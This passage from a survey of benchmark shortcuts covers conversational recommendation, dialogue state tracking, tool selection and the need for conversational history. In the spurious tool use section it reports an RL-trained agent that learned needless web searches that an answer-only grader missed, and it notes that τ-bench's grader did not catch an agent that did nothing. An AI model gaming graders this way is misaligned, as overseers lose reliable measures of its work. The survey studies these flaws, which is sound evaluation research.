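Copying a name from the conversation is usually correct in state tracking, but it is a shortcut in conversational recommendation, where a system suggests films in a chat. He, Steck and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Conversational Recommenders*, found that the usual scoring treats every film the human recommender mentions as a recommendation. In their example, the recommender suggests *Terminator* and later mentions it again while discussing it, and the benchmark counts the second mention as a new correct answer.

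He and colleagues tried a rule that lists the films already mentioned, starting with the most recent. It beat most earlier systems even though it never suggests a new film. Similarly, repeating object IDs came close to the SIMMC baseline. When He and colleagues counted only films that were new to the conversation, the number of correct first choices fell by more than 60% on average across the systems.

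When repeated films are removed from the answers, the number of correct first choices falls by much more than the share of answers removed. Repeats make up a little over 15% of the answers in INSPIRED, one of the datasets. If they supply 60% of a system's correct first choices, the system is about eight times as likely to be right on a repeat as on a new film, and its score mostly measures how well it repeats what people have said.

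He and colleagues then removed the repeats from the training and test data and retrained the older systems. General-purpose language models with no training on the task now did best on all three datasets, but their scores were still low. GPT-4's first choice matched the recorded film 6.6% of the time on INSPIRED, 4.6% on ReDIAL and 2.3% on a new collection of Reddit conversations, though a suggestion can be good without matching the recorded film. They also found that the language models tend to recommend popular films, so familiar names may still have an advantage after the repeats are gone.

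### Have language models already seen the test?

A language model's training data may include a public benchmark and its answers. He et al. guarded against this by taking their Reddit test conversations from December 2022, after the release of GPT-3.5. MultiWOZ lacks this safeguard because it has been public since 2018.

King and Flanigan (2024), in *Unsupervised End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue with LLMs*, built a dialogue system meant to learn MultiWOZ's task without labelled conversations. It uses StarCoder, a model that specialises in program code. Labels in StarCoder's training data would have undermined the claim that the system learns without them, so they checked. They found fewer than 0.06% of MultiWOZ's labelled turns in the data, and fewer than half of those matches were authentic.

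That is reassuring for StarCoder, but it is little evidence about models trained on other text, and a search for labelled turns could miss conversations copied without their labels. Replacing names in the test conversations makes it possible to check for memorisation without access to the training data. A model that had memorised a conversation would tend to write the original hotel where the user now names another. Each test would need newly drawn names, because the altered sets are also public and could be memorised too.

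## Do models read the descriptions of slots and tools, or go by their names?

Each slot in SGD's schemas has a short name, such as `city`, and a description, such as "Name of the city". A tracker that uses the descriptions can handle a new service, but one that has merely learned to put place names under `city` works only if the new service also uses that name.

SGD's own test can't separate these two trackers well, even though most of its test turns involve a service absent from training. *SGD-X* (Lee, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) points out that 65% of the slot names and 71% of the intent names in those new services also occur in the training schemas. The style of the descriptions repeats too, with every description of a yes-or-no slot starting with either "Boolean flag" or "Whether".

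### The same services in other people's words

SGD-X keeps SGD's conversations but rewrites its schemas, using wording from more than 400 crowdworkers. To get a new name for a slot or intent, the team showed a worker only its description and asked for a short name that would fit. To get a new description, they usually showed only the name. This kept workers from copying the wording they were replacing.

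The team checked the results by hand and kept five versions of every name and description. They sorted these by distance from the original, so version 1 of each schema uses the closest wording and version 5 the most distant. On average, 8% of the test slot names and 2% of the intent names now match a name in the original training schemas.

Lee and colleagues trained two trackers, SGP-DST (based on the language model BERT) and T5DST (based on T5), on the original schemas and tested them on the rewritten ones. The table shows their joint goal accuracy.

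| Tracker | Services | Original wording | Average of the five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGP-DST | All | 60.5 | 49.9 |
| SGP-DST | In training | 80.1 | 60.7 |
| SGP-DST | New | 54.0 | 46.3 |
| T5DST | All | 72.6 | 64.0 |
| T5DST | In training | 89.7 | 79.3 |
| T5DST | New | 66.9 | 58.9 |

SGP-DST lost 18% of its overall score and T5DST lost 12%. SGP-DST's largest loss, more than 19 points, was on services it had seen in training. Only the wording of their schemas had changed, so the model had probably memorized much of the original wording.

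Small changes to a schema's wording were enough to cause errors. When a user asked about the weather in Portland, T5DST filled the slot `city` correctly but left it empty when it was renamed `city_name` and described as "Name of place". When another user wanted to pay by Visa, T5DST recorded a credit card under the original schema but an app balance when the slot was renamed `money_withdrawal_source`. Lee and colleagues suspect that "withdrawal" led the model to "balance" because both words occur in a banking schema from training.

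"Name of place" is also a vaguer description than "Name of the city", so the crowdworkers may have made some slots harder for any reader. This can't explain most of the loss, because T5DST scored 73.3 on SGD-X when the team added the rewritten schemas to its training data, slightly more than its original 72.6. That model had an advantage on the familiar services, since it had trained on their exact new wording, but the score suggests that the rewritten schemas contain nearly all the information a tracker needs.

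Back-translation, a cheaper remedy, worked almost as well for T5DST. The team translated the training schemas into Mandarin, Korean and Japanese and back, then trained on all the versions. T5DST's score on SGD-X rose from 64.0 to 70.8 and SGP-DST's from 49.9 to 54.1, even though one translation rendered "amount" as "sheep". Training on varied town names had similarly helped other state trackers.

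### Measuring sensitivity to wording

Lee and colleagues' schema sensitivity measures how much a tracker's answers depend on the wording. For each turn, it takes the scores under the five versions (1 if the dialogue state is right, 0 if it is wrong) and divides their standard deviation by their mean. It then averages the results over all turns. Two trackers can have the same average accuracy but different schema sensitivity. For example, one might get the same 60% of turns right under every version, while the other gets every turn right under three versions and wrong under two.

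| Versions under which a turn is right | Mean | Standard deviation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.447 | 0.56 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.548 | 0.91 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.447 | 2.24 |

The steady tracker has a sensitivity of 0 and the erratic one 0.91. T5DST's was 0.40 and SGP-DST's 0.52.

The measure counts a turn that is right under only one of the five versions four times as much as a turn that is right under four, although in both cases one version disagrees with the rest. For a turn that is always wrong, the formula gives 0/0. Lee and colleagues evidently count this as 0, since they note that a tracker can be inaccurate and still have low sensitivity. A sensitivity score therefore means little without the average accuracy.

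### Random numbers in place of names

In *Description-Driven Task-Oriented Dialog Modeling*, Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2022) present D3ST, a tracker that does not need slot names. Its largest version handled unfamiliar place names best in the speech competition's tests. The researchers number the slot descriptions and put the list before the conversation. The tracker outputs numbers and values, and a program converts the numbers back into slots. The numbers are assigned at random for each training example. An album title may belong under 3 in one example and 0 in the next, so the tracker has to use the list.

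To see how much the descriptions contribute, the team also trained versions that received slot names or scrambled names after the numbers instead of descriptions. In this example from SGD, the user wants a song from the album *Summer Anthems*, accepts "No Other Love" and asks to hear it in the bedroom.

| Slot | Description format | Name format | Scrambled format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 0: playback device on which the song is to be played | 1: `music_2-playback_device` | 1: `psuekc_l-2imceyibaca_dv` |
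| Artist | 1: name of the artist the song is performed by | 3: `music_2-artist` | 3: `satriti_2-sumc` |
| Song | 2: name of the song | 4: `music_2-song_name` | 4: `_-onassng2_cemmui` |
| Album | 3: album the song belongs to | 2: `music_2-album` | 2: `umm2uisc_bal-` |
| Genre | 4: genre of the song | 0: `music_2-genre` | 0: `e-e_ciugs2mrn` |

In the description format, the right answer is 0 = bedroom speaker, 2 = no other love, 3 = summer anthems. In the other two formats, it is 1 = bedroom speaker, 2 = summer anthems, 4 = no other love. (The paper prints the second answer for all three formats, which doesn't fit its own numbering of the descriptions.)

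D3ST reassigns its numbers for each training example, so a model can't use them to predict the answer. SIMMC's scene IDs could help a model do so because their numbering was only partly random.

The table shows joint goal accuracy, with schema sensitivity in the last column. "Large" has about 800 million parameters and "XXL" 11 billion.

| Text after each number | Model | MultiWOZ 2.1 | SGD | SGD-X average | Sensitivity |
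|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Large | 54.5 | 80.0 | 75.3 | 0.26 |
| Description | XXL | 57.8 | 86.4 | 77.8 | 0.27 |
| Name | Large | 55.1 | 73.7 | 66.9 | 0.37 |
| Name | XXL | 57.5 | 79.7 | 73.0 | 0.35 |
| Scrambled name | XXL | 57.6 | 64.8 | 67.1 | 0.51 |

On MultiWOZ, the XXL model scored as well with scrambled names as with full descriptions. Since MultiWOZ tests no new slots, the model could simply learn which scrambled name goes with which kind of value. (The Large model had trouble learning from scrambled names at all, and the team stopped its training early.)

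On SGD, scrambling the names lowered the XXL model's score by more than 21 points to 64.8, which is still surprisingly high. Since 77% of the test turns involve a new service, the model must have got about half of those turns right. Some of the meaning probably survived, because each scrambled name was an anagram of the real one and the input still listed the options for some slots, such as "bedroom speaker" and "tv".

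The tracker performed better with descriptions than with names on both SGD and SGD-X, but removing the names shifted some of its dependence to the wording of the descriptions. The XXL model lost 8.6 points on the rewritten schemas, compared with 4.7 for the Large model, and on version 5 it scored 68.9, no better than the Large model's 69.1.

Descriptions can also omit information that a tracker needs. The XXL model scored 75.9 on MultiWOZ 2.4 after training on MultiWOZ, but 28.9 after training only on SGD. Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to conventions that differ between the datasets and aren't written in any schema.

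### Masking the names of functions

Language models that use software tools get a similar list. Each tool, or function, has a name, a description and named parameters, and the model has to pick a tool and fill in its parameters. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) connects SGD's schemas with the Model Context Protocol, a current standard for linking AI applications to tools from many developers.

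*Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how names can mislead such a model. If `fetch_data` retrieved user records from a database in training, the model may choose it for that purpose in a system where `fetch_data` does something else. If `timeout` took a number of seconds in training, the model may write 10 where the new function expects the text "10s".

To test whether models rely on names, the team replaced the function and parameter names in Seal-Tools, a tool-use benchmark, with random strings. The descriptions still explained every function, but the score of xLAM-1B, a model specialised in calling functions, fell sharply. The score of the team's own model, Hammer, fell much less.

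Hammer's training uses function masking, which is similar to D3ST's random numbering. Suppose a training example offers `get_weather(city)` and the right answer is `get_weather(city="Paris")`. Masking might change the function to `q7fT(zk2)` and the answer to `q7fT(zk2="Paris")`, but leave the description the same. The model can then identify the right function only from its description, and the strings don't help it with other examples.

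Lin and colleagues applied their recipe to the same family of base models that xLAM uses. Their 7-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 74.9 over five tests, compared with 67.7 for xLAM. It scored 16 points higher than xLAM on Seal-Tools and 26 higher on NexusRaven, but four to six points lower on the two API-Bank tests. The recipe also includes 7,500 examples in which no function fits the request, so the improvement may not come from masking alone.

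In a separate experiment, the team varied only the share of masked examples while training a small model on Seal-Tools, then tested the model on Seal-Tools and API-Bank. Heavy masking slowed learning on Seal-Tools, where the familiar names were still useful, but improved results on API-Bank. Filtering easy examples out of MultiWOZ had a similar drawback.

### Renaming and reordering tools

More recent models still make mistakes when a tool has an unexpected name. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested two open models on about 1,000 requests, each with exactly one suitable tool on the list. They then replaced that tool with an equivalent one with a different name. This raised the share of requests for which the model chose a wrong or nonexistent tool from 22.8% to 50.4% for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and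 from 19.4% to 47.6% for Qwen 3.5 (9 billion). Rewriting the description raised the rates by only about ten points.

The team also gave six models requests without any list of tools. On average, each model used its favourite tool name for a request in 61% to 78% of its attempts. The stronger this preference, the more often the model made errors when the list contained a different name. Existing methods for reducing such errors increased them, because developers had tuned the methods on the original names.

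| Llama 3.1, wrong-tool rate | Original tools | Equivalent tool, new name | New description |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22.8% | 50.4% | 31.6% |
| Gorilla, an existing training method | 13.2% | 58.9% | 34.5% |
| EscapeGuard, the team's method | 7.4% | 8.6% | 8.0% |

EscapeGuard uses a small classifier on the model's internal activity to detect when the list conflicts with the model's habits, then increases the weight the model gives to the list's names and descriptions. It adds no information about the tools, so the original list must have contained enough information for the model to choose correctly in most of the failed cases. However, the classifier learned from similar conflicts, and the method helped less when the team added tools with confusingly similar names.

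Names matter much less when several tools can do the same job. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) gave five recent commercial models sets of equivalent tools, changing one field at a time and rotating the tools' positions in the list. In tests with three tools, changing a tool's name had a clear effect in only 6 of 29 comparisons, while changing its parameters had one in 23 of 28. When two tools for placing an order differed only in name, all five models picked the first on the list at least 92% of the time. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small OpenAI models also chose the first of several identical listings far more often than the others.

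Picking the first of two equivalent tools doesn't harm the user, though it is unfair to the other tool's developer. Li and colleagues also tested a case where the choice mattered, with a request to copy someone in on an email and only one tool that had a field for this. Every model chose that tool, even when it came second, so the models seem to have used position only to choose between tools that were otherwise equivalent.

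Other experiments suggest that descriptions influence models' tool choices more than names do, but not always by explaining what a tool does. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that scrambling descriptions shifted models' choices among equivalent tools more than scrambling names did. According to *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), adding a sentence that praised a tool and urged its use, but gave no information about what it does, made GPT-4.1 choose that tool more than seven times as often as an otherwise identical one.

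Blankenstein and colleagues also showed that exposure to a tool in training can make a model choose it more often. They trained Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) further on text full of references to one of five equivalent tools. The model then chose that tool 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6% but still below the 20% that an even split would give.

### When a name carries information

A model may do worse after a renaming because it relied on a memorised name, or because the old name contained something it needed. For example, Li and colleagues renamed the parameter `to` as `recipient_id` in a tool for sending email, and the models' use of the tool fell to between 1% and 10%, when an even choice would have been about half. Renaming it `receiver` left use between 35% and 51%. Neither result depends on matching words in the request, since "receiver" never appeared there. The models probably avoided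 `recipient_id` because they had only an email address and the name reasonably suggests an account number. When both versions had the same description of the field, the drop disappeared.

Random strings remove this kind of information entirely. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced every function name with a label such as `func_12` and made the parameter names meaningless. On a set of 1,200 functions with detailed descriptions, performance fell by about 3%. On two sets with generic tools and less helpful descriptions, it fell almost to zero. We can't tell from those two results whether the models had memorised the names, because the remaining text may not have been enough for anyone to choose correctly.

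*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) replaced 15 tool names with labels from `tool_00` to `tool_14` and kept the descriptions. Qwen 3 (4 billion parameters) still chose correctly every time, so the descriptions must have contained enough information to choose the right tool. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 of the same size fell from 100% to 80%, which missing information can't explain. *EO-Gym* (2026) makes a smaller change for agents that analyse satellite data, using synonyms in tool names so that `compute_vegetation_mask` becomes `derive_vegetation_mask`. This preserves the meaning, but a model can still recognise the rest of the name.

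A steady score after a renaming is also ambiguous, because the model may have read the descriptions, or it may have used the parameter names, the listed options or the order of the tools.

### A tag that triggers a search

An agent can also learn to associate a tool with something in the request. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, studied this in question answering and mathematics, not dialogue. They trained Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model could search the web or run Python code, and received a reward only for a correct final answer.

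The training set had 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which Python is useful. In each run, the team added one cue, such as a label resembling an entry in a web index, to all the factual questions. They then added the same cue to mathematics problems and measured how much the search rate rose, in percentage points.

| Cue | GSM8K (school mathematics) | DeepMath (harder problems) |
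|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | +39.2 | +19.9 |
| "Reference" tag | +20.1 | +7.7 |
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | +9.5 | +21.7 |

The agent searched on 40.1% of the GSM8K problems with the web-index label and on 0.9% without it. Accuracy hardly changed (83.0% and 84.4%), because the agent could ignore what it found. A grader that checks only the final answer would not detect the extra searches, just as τ-bench's grader did not detect that an agent had done nothing.

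The reverse experiment showed little effect. The team added code-related cues, such as a Python notebook header, to the mathematics problems in training and to factual questions in the test. Python use rose by at most 5.2 points, about as much as in agents trained without cues.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the agent had learned each task. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%. When they swapped the cues, code-related cues on factual questions increased needless searching by at most 3.5 points, so the cue apparently also has to suggest the tool. Search-related cues on mathematics problems did not clearly increase Python use.

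The explanation fits these results, but the evidence comes from one model, one run per condition and two tasks that differ in many ways besides how well the agent learned them. A more direct test would be to continue training until the agent improved at mathematics and then try the code-related cues again.

The agent also learned the shortcut only when the pattern in the training data was strong. With the instruction about answer tags as the cue, needless searches on DeepMath rose by 11.7 points when 80% of the training examples with the cue were factual questions, but did not rise when 70% were. Rewarding the choice of tool directly also prevented the shortcut. A second language model judged whether each call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the agent's reward by half the value of a correct answer. After this training, the agent searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics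 problems, with or without the cue.

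## How often does a benchmark need the earlier conversation?

Suppose a user asks for a hotel in the north and later adds "for two nights". A tracker can add the two nights to the dialogue state without using the earlier request, because the existing entries stay in the state. Very few user turns in the two main text-only benchmarks, MultiWOZ and SGD, depend on the earlier conversation. *What Did You Say?* (Jakobovits, Piccinno and Altun, 2022) found that only 3.52% of user turns in MultiWOZ's test set and 9.58% of those in SGD's require information from before the latest exchange.

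### Measuring how far back the information lies

Conversational distance is the number of turns a system has to look back to find what it needs for the current state update, which contains only new or changed values. A value in the user's current turn has distance 0, and a value in the assistant's turn just before it has distance 1. If an update contains several values, the turn takes the largest distance among them. Jakobovits and colleagues count an assistant turn and the user turn that follows it as one exchange, and they call a turn conversational only if it needs information from before the latest exchange, which means a distance of 2 or more.

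To find these distances, they search for each new value, starting with the user's current turn. They look first for the exact words, then for other ways of saying it (such as "thirty bucks" for $30), and then for wording that implies it, given some outside knowledge. If they find nothing, they go back one turn and search again. A program finds most of the matches, and a person inspects the rest.

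In an example conversation of six turns, the assistant asks how it can help, and the user asks for a hotel in the north from Friday. The assistant suggests the Lark House, and she asks to book it for two nights. The assistant confirms the booking. In the sixth turn, she asks for a train to Ely on the day she checks in, arriving by 9:00.

| User turn | New value | Where it appears | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
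| 2 | Hotel area = north | Turn 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Hotel day = Friday | Turn 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Hotel name = Lark House | Turn 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Nights = 2 | Turn 4 | 0 |
| 6 | Train destination = Ely | Turn 6 | 0 |
| 6 | Train arrival = 09:00 | Turn 6 | 0 |
| 6 | Train day = Friday | Turn 2 | 4 |

The three user turns have distances of 0, 1 and 4, so only the last is conversational. A tracker given only the latest exchange would find six of the seven values and get one of the three updates wrong.

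The search stops at the most recent match, which may be a coincidence. If a party of four wants a table "for the same group, at 4", the time in the current turn also matches the number of people. The counts may therefore be slightly too low.

### Why SGD has more of these turns

| What the update needs | MultiWOZ 2.4 | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because no value changes | 32.63% | 45.66% |
| The current user turn | 53.12% | 35.25% |
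| The assistant's last turn as well | 10.73% | 9.51% |
| Something earlier | 3.52% | 9.58% |

Counting only the turns with a new value raises the shares in the last row to 5.2% on MultiWOZ and 17.6% on SGD.

Much of SGD's larger share comes from a rule about when to update the record. Suppose the assistant asks, "A table at Cascal at 6 pm, then?" The user asks whether it serves vegetarian food, hears that it does, and says yes to the booking. SGD adds the restaurant and time only at that yes, three turns after the assistant mentioned them. MultiWOZ would have added them when the user asked about the food, one turn after the mention, because its annotators record a value the assistant has mentioned even if the user has neither accepted nor rejected it. The same conversation can therefore count as conversational under SGD's rules but not under MultiWOZ's.

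Jakobovits and colleagues found a sharp peak at distance 3 in SGD, which fits this pattern. In MultiWOZ, most conversational turns are spread fairly evenly over distances of 3 to 5. SGD's writers also had to spell out slot values, so they couldn't use phrases such as "the first one". A tracker needs the older turn to fill in the table at Cascal, but this tests little beyond finding a proposal the user has just accepted.

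Both benchmarks also rarely require a tracker to discard earlier information. Users drop a requirement, or say they no longer have a preference, in 2.08% of turns in MultiWOZ and 0.27% in SGD. But in 12.7% of MultiWOZ's turns, a value takes a different form in the conversation than in the record, so the benchmark tests spelling and paraphrase more than memory.

### References that the tracker doesn't resolve

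SMCalFlow, a dataset of conversations about calendars and other everyday tasks, looks much more demanding. Its trackers translate each request into a short program. In 29.19% of turns, the program calls `refer()`, which stands for something mentioned earlier, and in 8.77% it calls `revise()`, which changes an earlier request.

However, if a user asks who is coming to "that meeting", the correct program only has to call `refer()` and perhaps specify that the target is a meeting. A separate model is supposed to identify which meeting the user means. Outside researchers can't train that model, because the public release omits the results of running the earlier programs. They can test whether a tracker detects a reference, which it may do from the word "that" alone, but not whether it finds the right meeting.

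The scores are consistent with this. Jakobovits and colleagues trained a version of T5 on SMCalFlow. It got 78.5% of the programs exactly right when given only the latest exchange and 79.1% when given the full conversation. The best system in their comparison scored 80.4% using only the user's current turn.

### What a trained tracker gains from history

They ran the same experiment on MultiWOZ and SGD, training a separate T5 model (about 250 million parameters) on each kind of input. They scored each tracker in two ways. In the first, the scorer adds the tracker's update to the correct record from the previous turn, so a mistake counts only once. The tracker doesn't need to have seen that record. The second is ordinary joint goal accuracy, in which the tracker builds on its own record and carries its mistakes forward.

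| Input | MultiWOZ, correct previous record | MultiWOZ, own record | SGD, correct previous record | SGD, own record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current user turn | 77.19 | 43.00 | 63.20 | 22.96 |
| With the assistant's last turn | 85.71 | 59.43 | 69.89 | 28.66 |
| With the previous state too | 89.13 | 66.16 | 73.06 | 35.25 |
| Full conversation | 89.92 | 68.91 | 78.07 | 43.65 |

With the correct previous record, extending the input from the latest exchange to the full conversation adds 4.2 points on MultiWOZ and 8.2 on SGD, close to the shares of turns that need older information (3.5% and 9.6%). The match is partly coincidence, since only 68% of the MultiWOZ turns that became correct with the full conversation had a distance of 2 or more. The previous state is almost as useful as the whole conversation on MultiWOZ, but less useful on SGD because the state leaves out values the user hasn't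 yet confirmed.

History looks far more valuable when the tracker uses its own record. On MultiWOZ, the gap between the first and last rows is 26 points, compared with 13 when the scorer supplies the correct record. Compounding can explain this. If a tracker gets each update right with probability p, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake, its record is still correct after t user turns with probability pᵗ. MultiWOZ conversations average about 14 turns, seven of them by the user, so the expected score is roughly

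(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵ + p⁶ + p⁷) / 7

| Input | p | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current user turn | 0.772 | 40 | 43 |
| With the assistant's last turn | 0.857 | 57 | 59 |
| Full conversation | 0.899 | 67 | 69 |

Early mistakes carried forward therefore account for nearly all of the difference between the two measures on MultiWOZ. (The formula fits SGD less well. It predicts 33 with the full conversation, against a measured 44, so SGD's mistakes probably cluster in fewer conversations or get corrected more often.)

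Someone who wants to use the tracker for bookings needs the ordinary score, which shows how often the whole record is right. The score when the tracker is given the correct previous record is better for finding out what information a turn requires, because an earlier mistake about the hotel doesn't count again when the user asks for a taxi.

### What the average hides

A tracker that handled the latest exchange perfectly but failed on every turn that needs anything older would still get 96.48% of MultiWOZ's updates right, and 90.42% of SGD's. Making it perfect on the older information too would add only 3.5 points on MultiWOZ.

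Ordinary joint goal accuracy would penalise the tracker more, because each failure also makes later turns count as wrong. The formula above gives the tracker a score of about 87 on MultiWOZ. The true score would probably be higher, because these failures can't occur at the start of a conversation and so affect fewer turns. The best MultiWOZ score that Jakobovits and colleagues list is 73.62. A tracker that couldn't look back beyond the latest exchange could therefore, in principle, have beaten the best system of the time by about 13 points.

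Scoring the turns that need history separately would reveal a tracker that ignores earlier turns. SIMMC's clarification exchanges allow this split because the customer makes her original request two turns before she answers the clarifying question.

### Predicting the assistant's next action

Earlier turns also help little in predicting the assistant's next action, such as recommending a restaurant or asking for a date. In *Where is the context?*, Mosig, Vlasov and Nichol (2020) trained several models on MultiWOZ with up to ten past events as input, then with only two (the user's latest input and the assistant's action before it). F1 fell from 0.51 to 0.47 for one network and from 0.49 to 0.45 for another. A third, which read the raw text, scored 0.21 both times.

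Some of these actions cannot be predicted from any amount of history. When several restaurants are suitable, one human assistant recommends a favourite and another asks for more details. A model that memorised the last ten events scored only 0.84 on the conversations it had memorised. Mosig and colleagues merged similar actions and removed conversations in which the same history led to different actions. On the remaining data, the first network scored 0.92 with ten events and 0.93 with two.

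However, that cleaning left 1,691 of 8,534 conversations and may have removed some in which history mattered. When they merged the actions but kept all the conversations, the score of the model that read raw text fell from 0.72 with ten events to 0.67 with two. They describe the dataset as "nearly history independent", which is fair if "nearly" allows for a drop like this one. They conclude the same about Taskmaster-1, a set of orders and bookings in which one worker wrote both sides of each conversation, but scores there were so low (0.13 with ten events, 0.10 with two) that they are weak evidence either way.

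Mosig and colleagues suspect that the cause is using paid workers who pretend to want something. A worker who doesn't need a hotel has no reason to compare hotels or change her mind, and has an incentive to finish quickly. The researchers suggest describing a situation to the workers and letting them explore the options, but did not test whether this produces richer conversations.

### Questions about pictures

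VisDial's creators reported that 98% of its conversations contain something, such as a pronoun, that requires the earlier dialogue. In *History for Visual Dialog*, Agarwal, Bui and colleagues (2020) checked individual questions by showing crowdworkers a picture and one question, without the conversation, and asking whether they could answer it. For 885 questions, at least two of three workers agreed.

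| Workers' verdict | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Can answer from the picture | 67.12% |
| Need the earlier conversation | 10.96% |
| Can answer using common sense | 10.62% |
| Can only guess | 6.67% |
| Can't tell | 3.84% |
| Question not relevant to the picture | 0.79% |

The two figures are compatible, because a conversation has ten questions and counts towards the 98% if just one of them contains a pronoun. Many pronouns also refer to nothing in particular, as in "Is it sunny?" The 11% is probably somewhat low, because some of the workers who could only guess might have done better with the conversation, and some who felt confident may have had the wrong man in mind for "he".

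Because few questions need history, the score on the full validation set again understates the difference between models. One way of adding history raised a model's ranking score from 70.8 to 71.3 out of 100 on the full set, but from 58.7 to 62.9 on the 97 questions that needed history.

### Do real conversations need more?

Paid workers can't be the whole explanation, because people who use chatbots for their own purposes also ask many questions that stand alone. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied logs of these conversations and classified 36.4% of the later user turns as self-contained. They had four models answer with all, some or none of the history, and a GPT-5 judge compared the replies. Keeping only the previous exchange often worked as well as keeping everything, but deleting all the history made the replies clearly worse.

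These users still depend on the earlier conversation much more than MultiWOZ's do. In a sample of 150 conversations, about 40% of the later user turns referred to nothing older than the previous exchange. On MultiWOZ, 96% of turns need nothing older. The comparison is loose, since a user can refer to an old turn that the model doesn't need in order to answer well. The judge's overall preferences are also averages, so they could hide serious failures on the few turns where an early detail was essential.

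### Benchmarks that require earlier turns

A benchmark can make the earlier conversation necessary by splitting a complete instruction into pieces and revealing them one at a time. When Laban and colleagues did this, average performance fell by 39%, according to *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026). The same instruction can also be given whole for comparison, so task difficulty alone can't explain the drop. But Huang, Choshen and colleagues object that conversations made this way lack the topic changes and self-contained follow-ups found in real ones.

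*When History Helps and Hurts* (Sun, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison using ReTurn, a benchmark of 7,000 tasks with images, video or sound. In one kind of task, the user asks a question about a clip, then shows another clip and wants the same question answered for it. In the other kind, the user asks a new question about an earlier clip while the current turn shows a different one. Either the question or the evidence is therefore available only in an earlier turn. Each task also has a version that supplies the question and the right clip together. Across 13 models, median accuracy was 93.7% on that version and 72.3% in conversation.

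The researchers also varied whether the other clip pointed to a wrong answer. These are the median scores for longer conversations, which had five user turns with a clip in each.

| Where the question and evidence are | The other clip | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier question, current clip | Supports the same answer | 79.5% |
| Earlier question, current clip | Supports a different answer | 48.5% |
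| Current question, earlier clip | Competes only weakly | 78.9% |
| Current question, earlier clip | Supports a plausible wrong answer | 19.9% |

In the first row, a model can be right by repeating its earlier answer, a shortcut that the second row removes. In the last row, the best models scored far above the median, with Qwen3.7-Plus reaching 79.2% on the visual tasks. Sun and colleagues refined the tasks so that history would have a measurable effect, mainly by testing them on an older model, Qwen3-Omni. The size of the drop partly reflects this refinement and doesn't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

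Hy-MultiTurn has 209 Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. In one, a user mentions cat hair on the couch, talks about other things for dozens of turns, and then asks for ten easy flowers for her home. Lilies are a wrong answer because they are poisonous to cats. The team fixed the correct answer and scoring rules first, then added from 5 to more than 40 irrelevant turns, rejecting any that would change or reveal the answer. They wrote each final request so that it can't be answered correctly without the earlier details. Running the models on the final request alone would directly test whether those details are needed.

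GPT-5.5 did best of the 22 model configurations, meeting every requirement in 41.1% of its responses. With partial credit it scored 77.2%, so many of the responses that failed still met some of the requirements. On the tasks where a word such as "it" referred to something more than 20 turns back, Grok 4.5 led with 78.0%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 76.6%, Kimi K3 with 73.9% and GPT-5.5 with 69.0%. Ye and colleagues chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly because they were difficult, which also lowers the scores.

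Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, built 256 conversations with four tasks each, which human annotators checked. A later request may leave out a detail given earlier, use a pronoun, or depend on something more than two turns back. Yu and colleagues report information hidden in the context for 100% of their benchmark, compared with 15.7% of version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. The 100% presumably counts whole conversations, since the first task in each has nothing before it.

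Their main result is that no model completed all four tasks in more than 15% of conversations. The figure is low largely because a model must get all four tasks right. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, got 61% of individual tasks right, and 0.61⁴ is about 0.14, almost exactly its score of 14.45% for whole conversations. Better evidence that models struggle with history is that none reached 50% on the tasks that depended on distant turns. Gemini's accuracy also fell from 78.1% on the first task to 50.4% on the fourth, though later tasks may be harder for other reasons. The models in the main results date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

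*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tests more recent agents with a much larger set of tools. Each conversation starts with a vague request, such as when the "big game" is. A simulated user reveals the team and month only if the agent asks, then makes two follow-up requests. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of nine agents, succeeded on 74.7% of first requests, 65.4% of second requests and 68.6% of third requests. It completed all three in 39.8% of conversations.

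All nine agents did worse on the follow-ups, but Gholami and colleagues warn that this doesn't isolate the effect of depending on earlier turns. The language model that grades each request receives only the tool results from that request. If an agent correctly reuses a date it looked up earlier, the grader may mark the date as made up. The simulated user is also instructed to build on the conversation, but its follow-ups don't necessarily depend on earlier turns. "When do the Lakers play next?" follows naturally from the first answer, but an agent could handle it without any history.

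## What happens when the test set is split around clarification questions?

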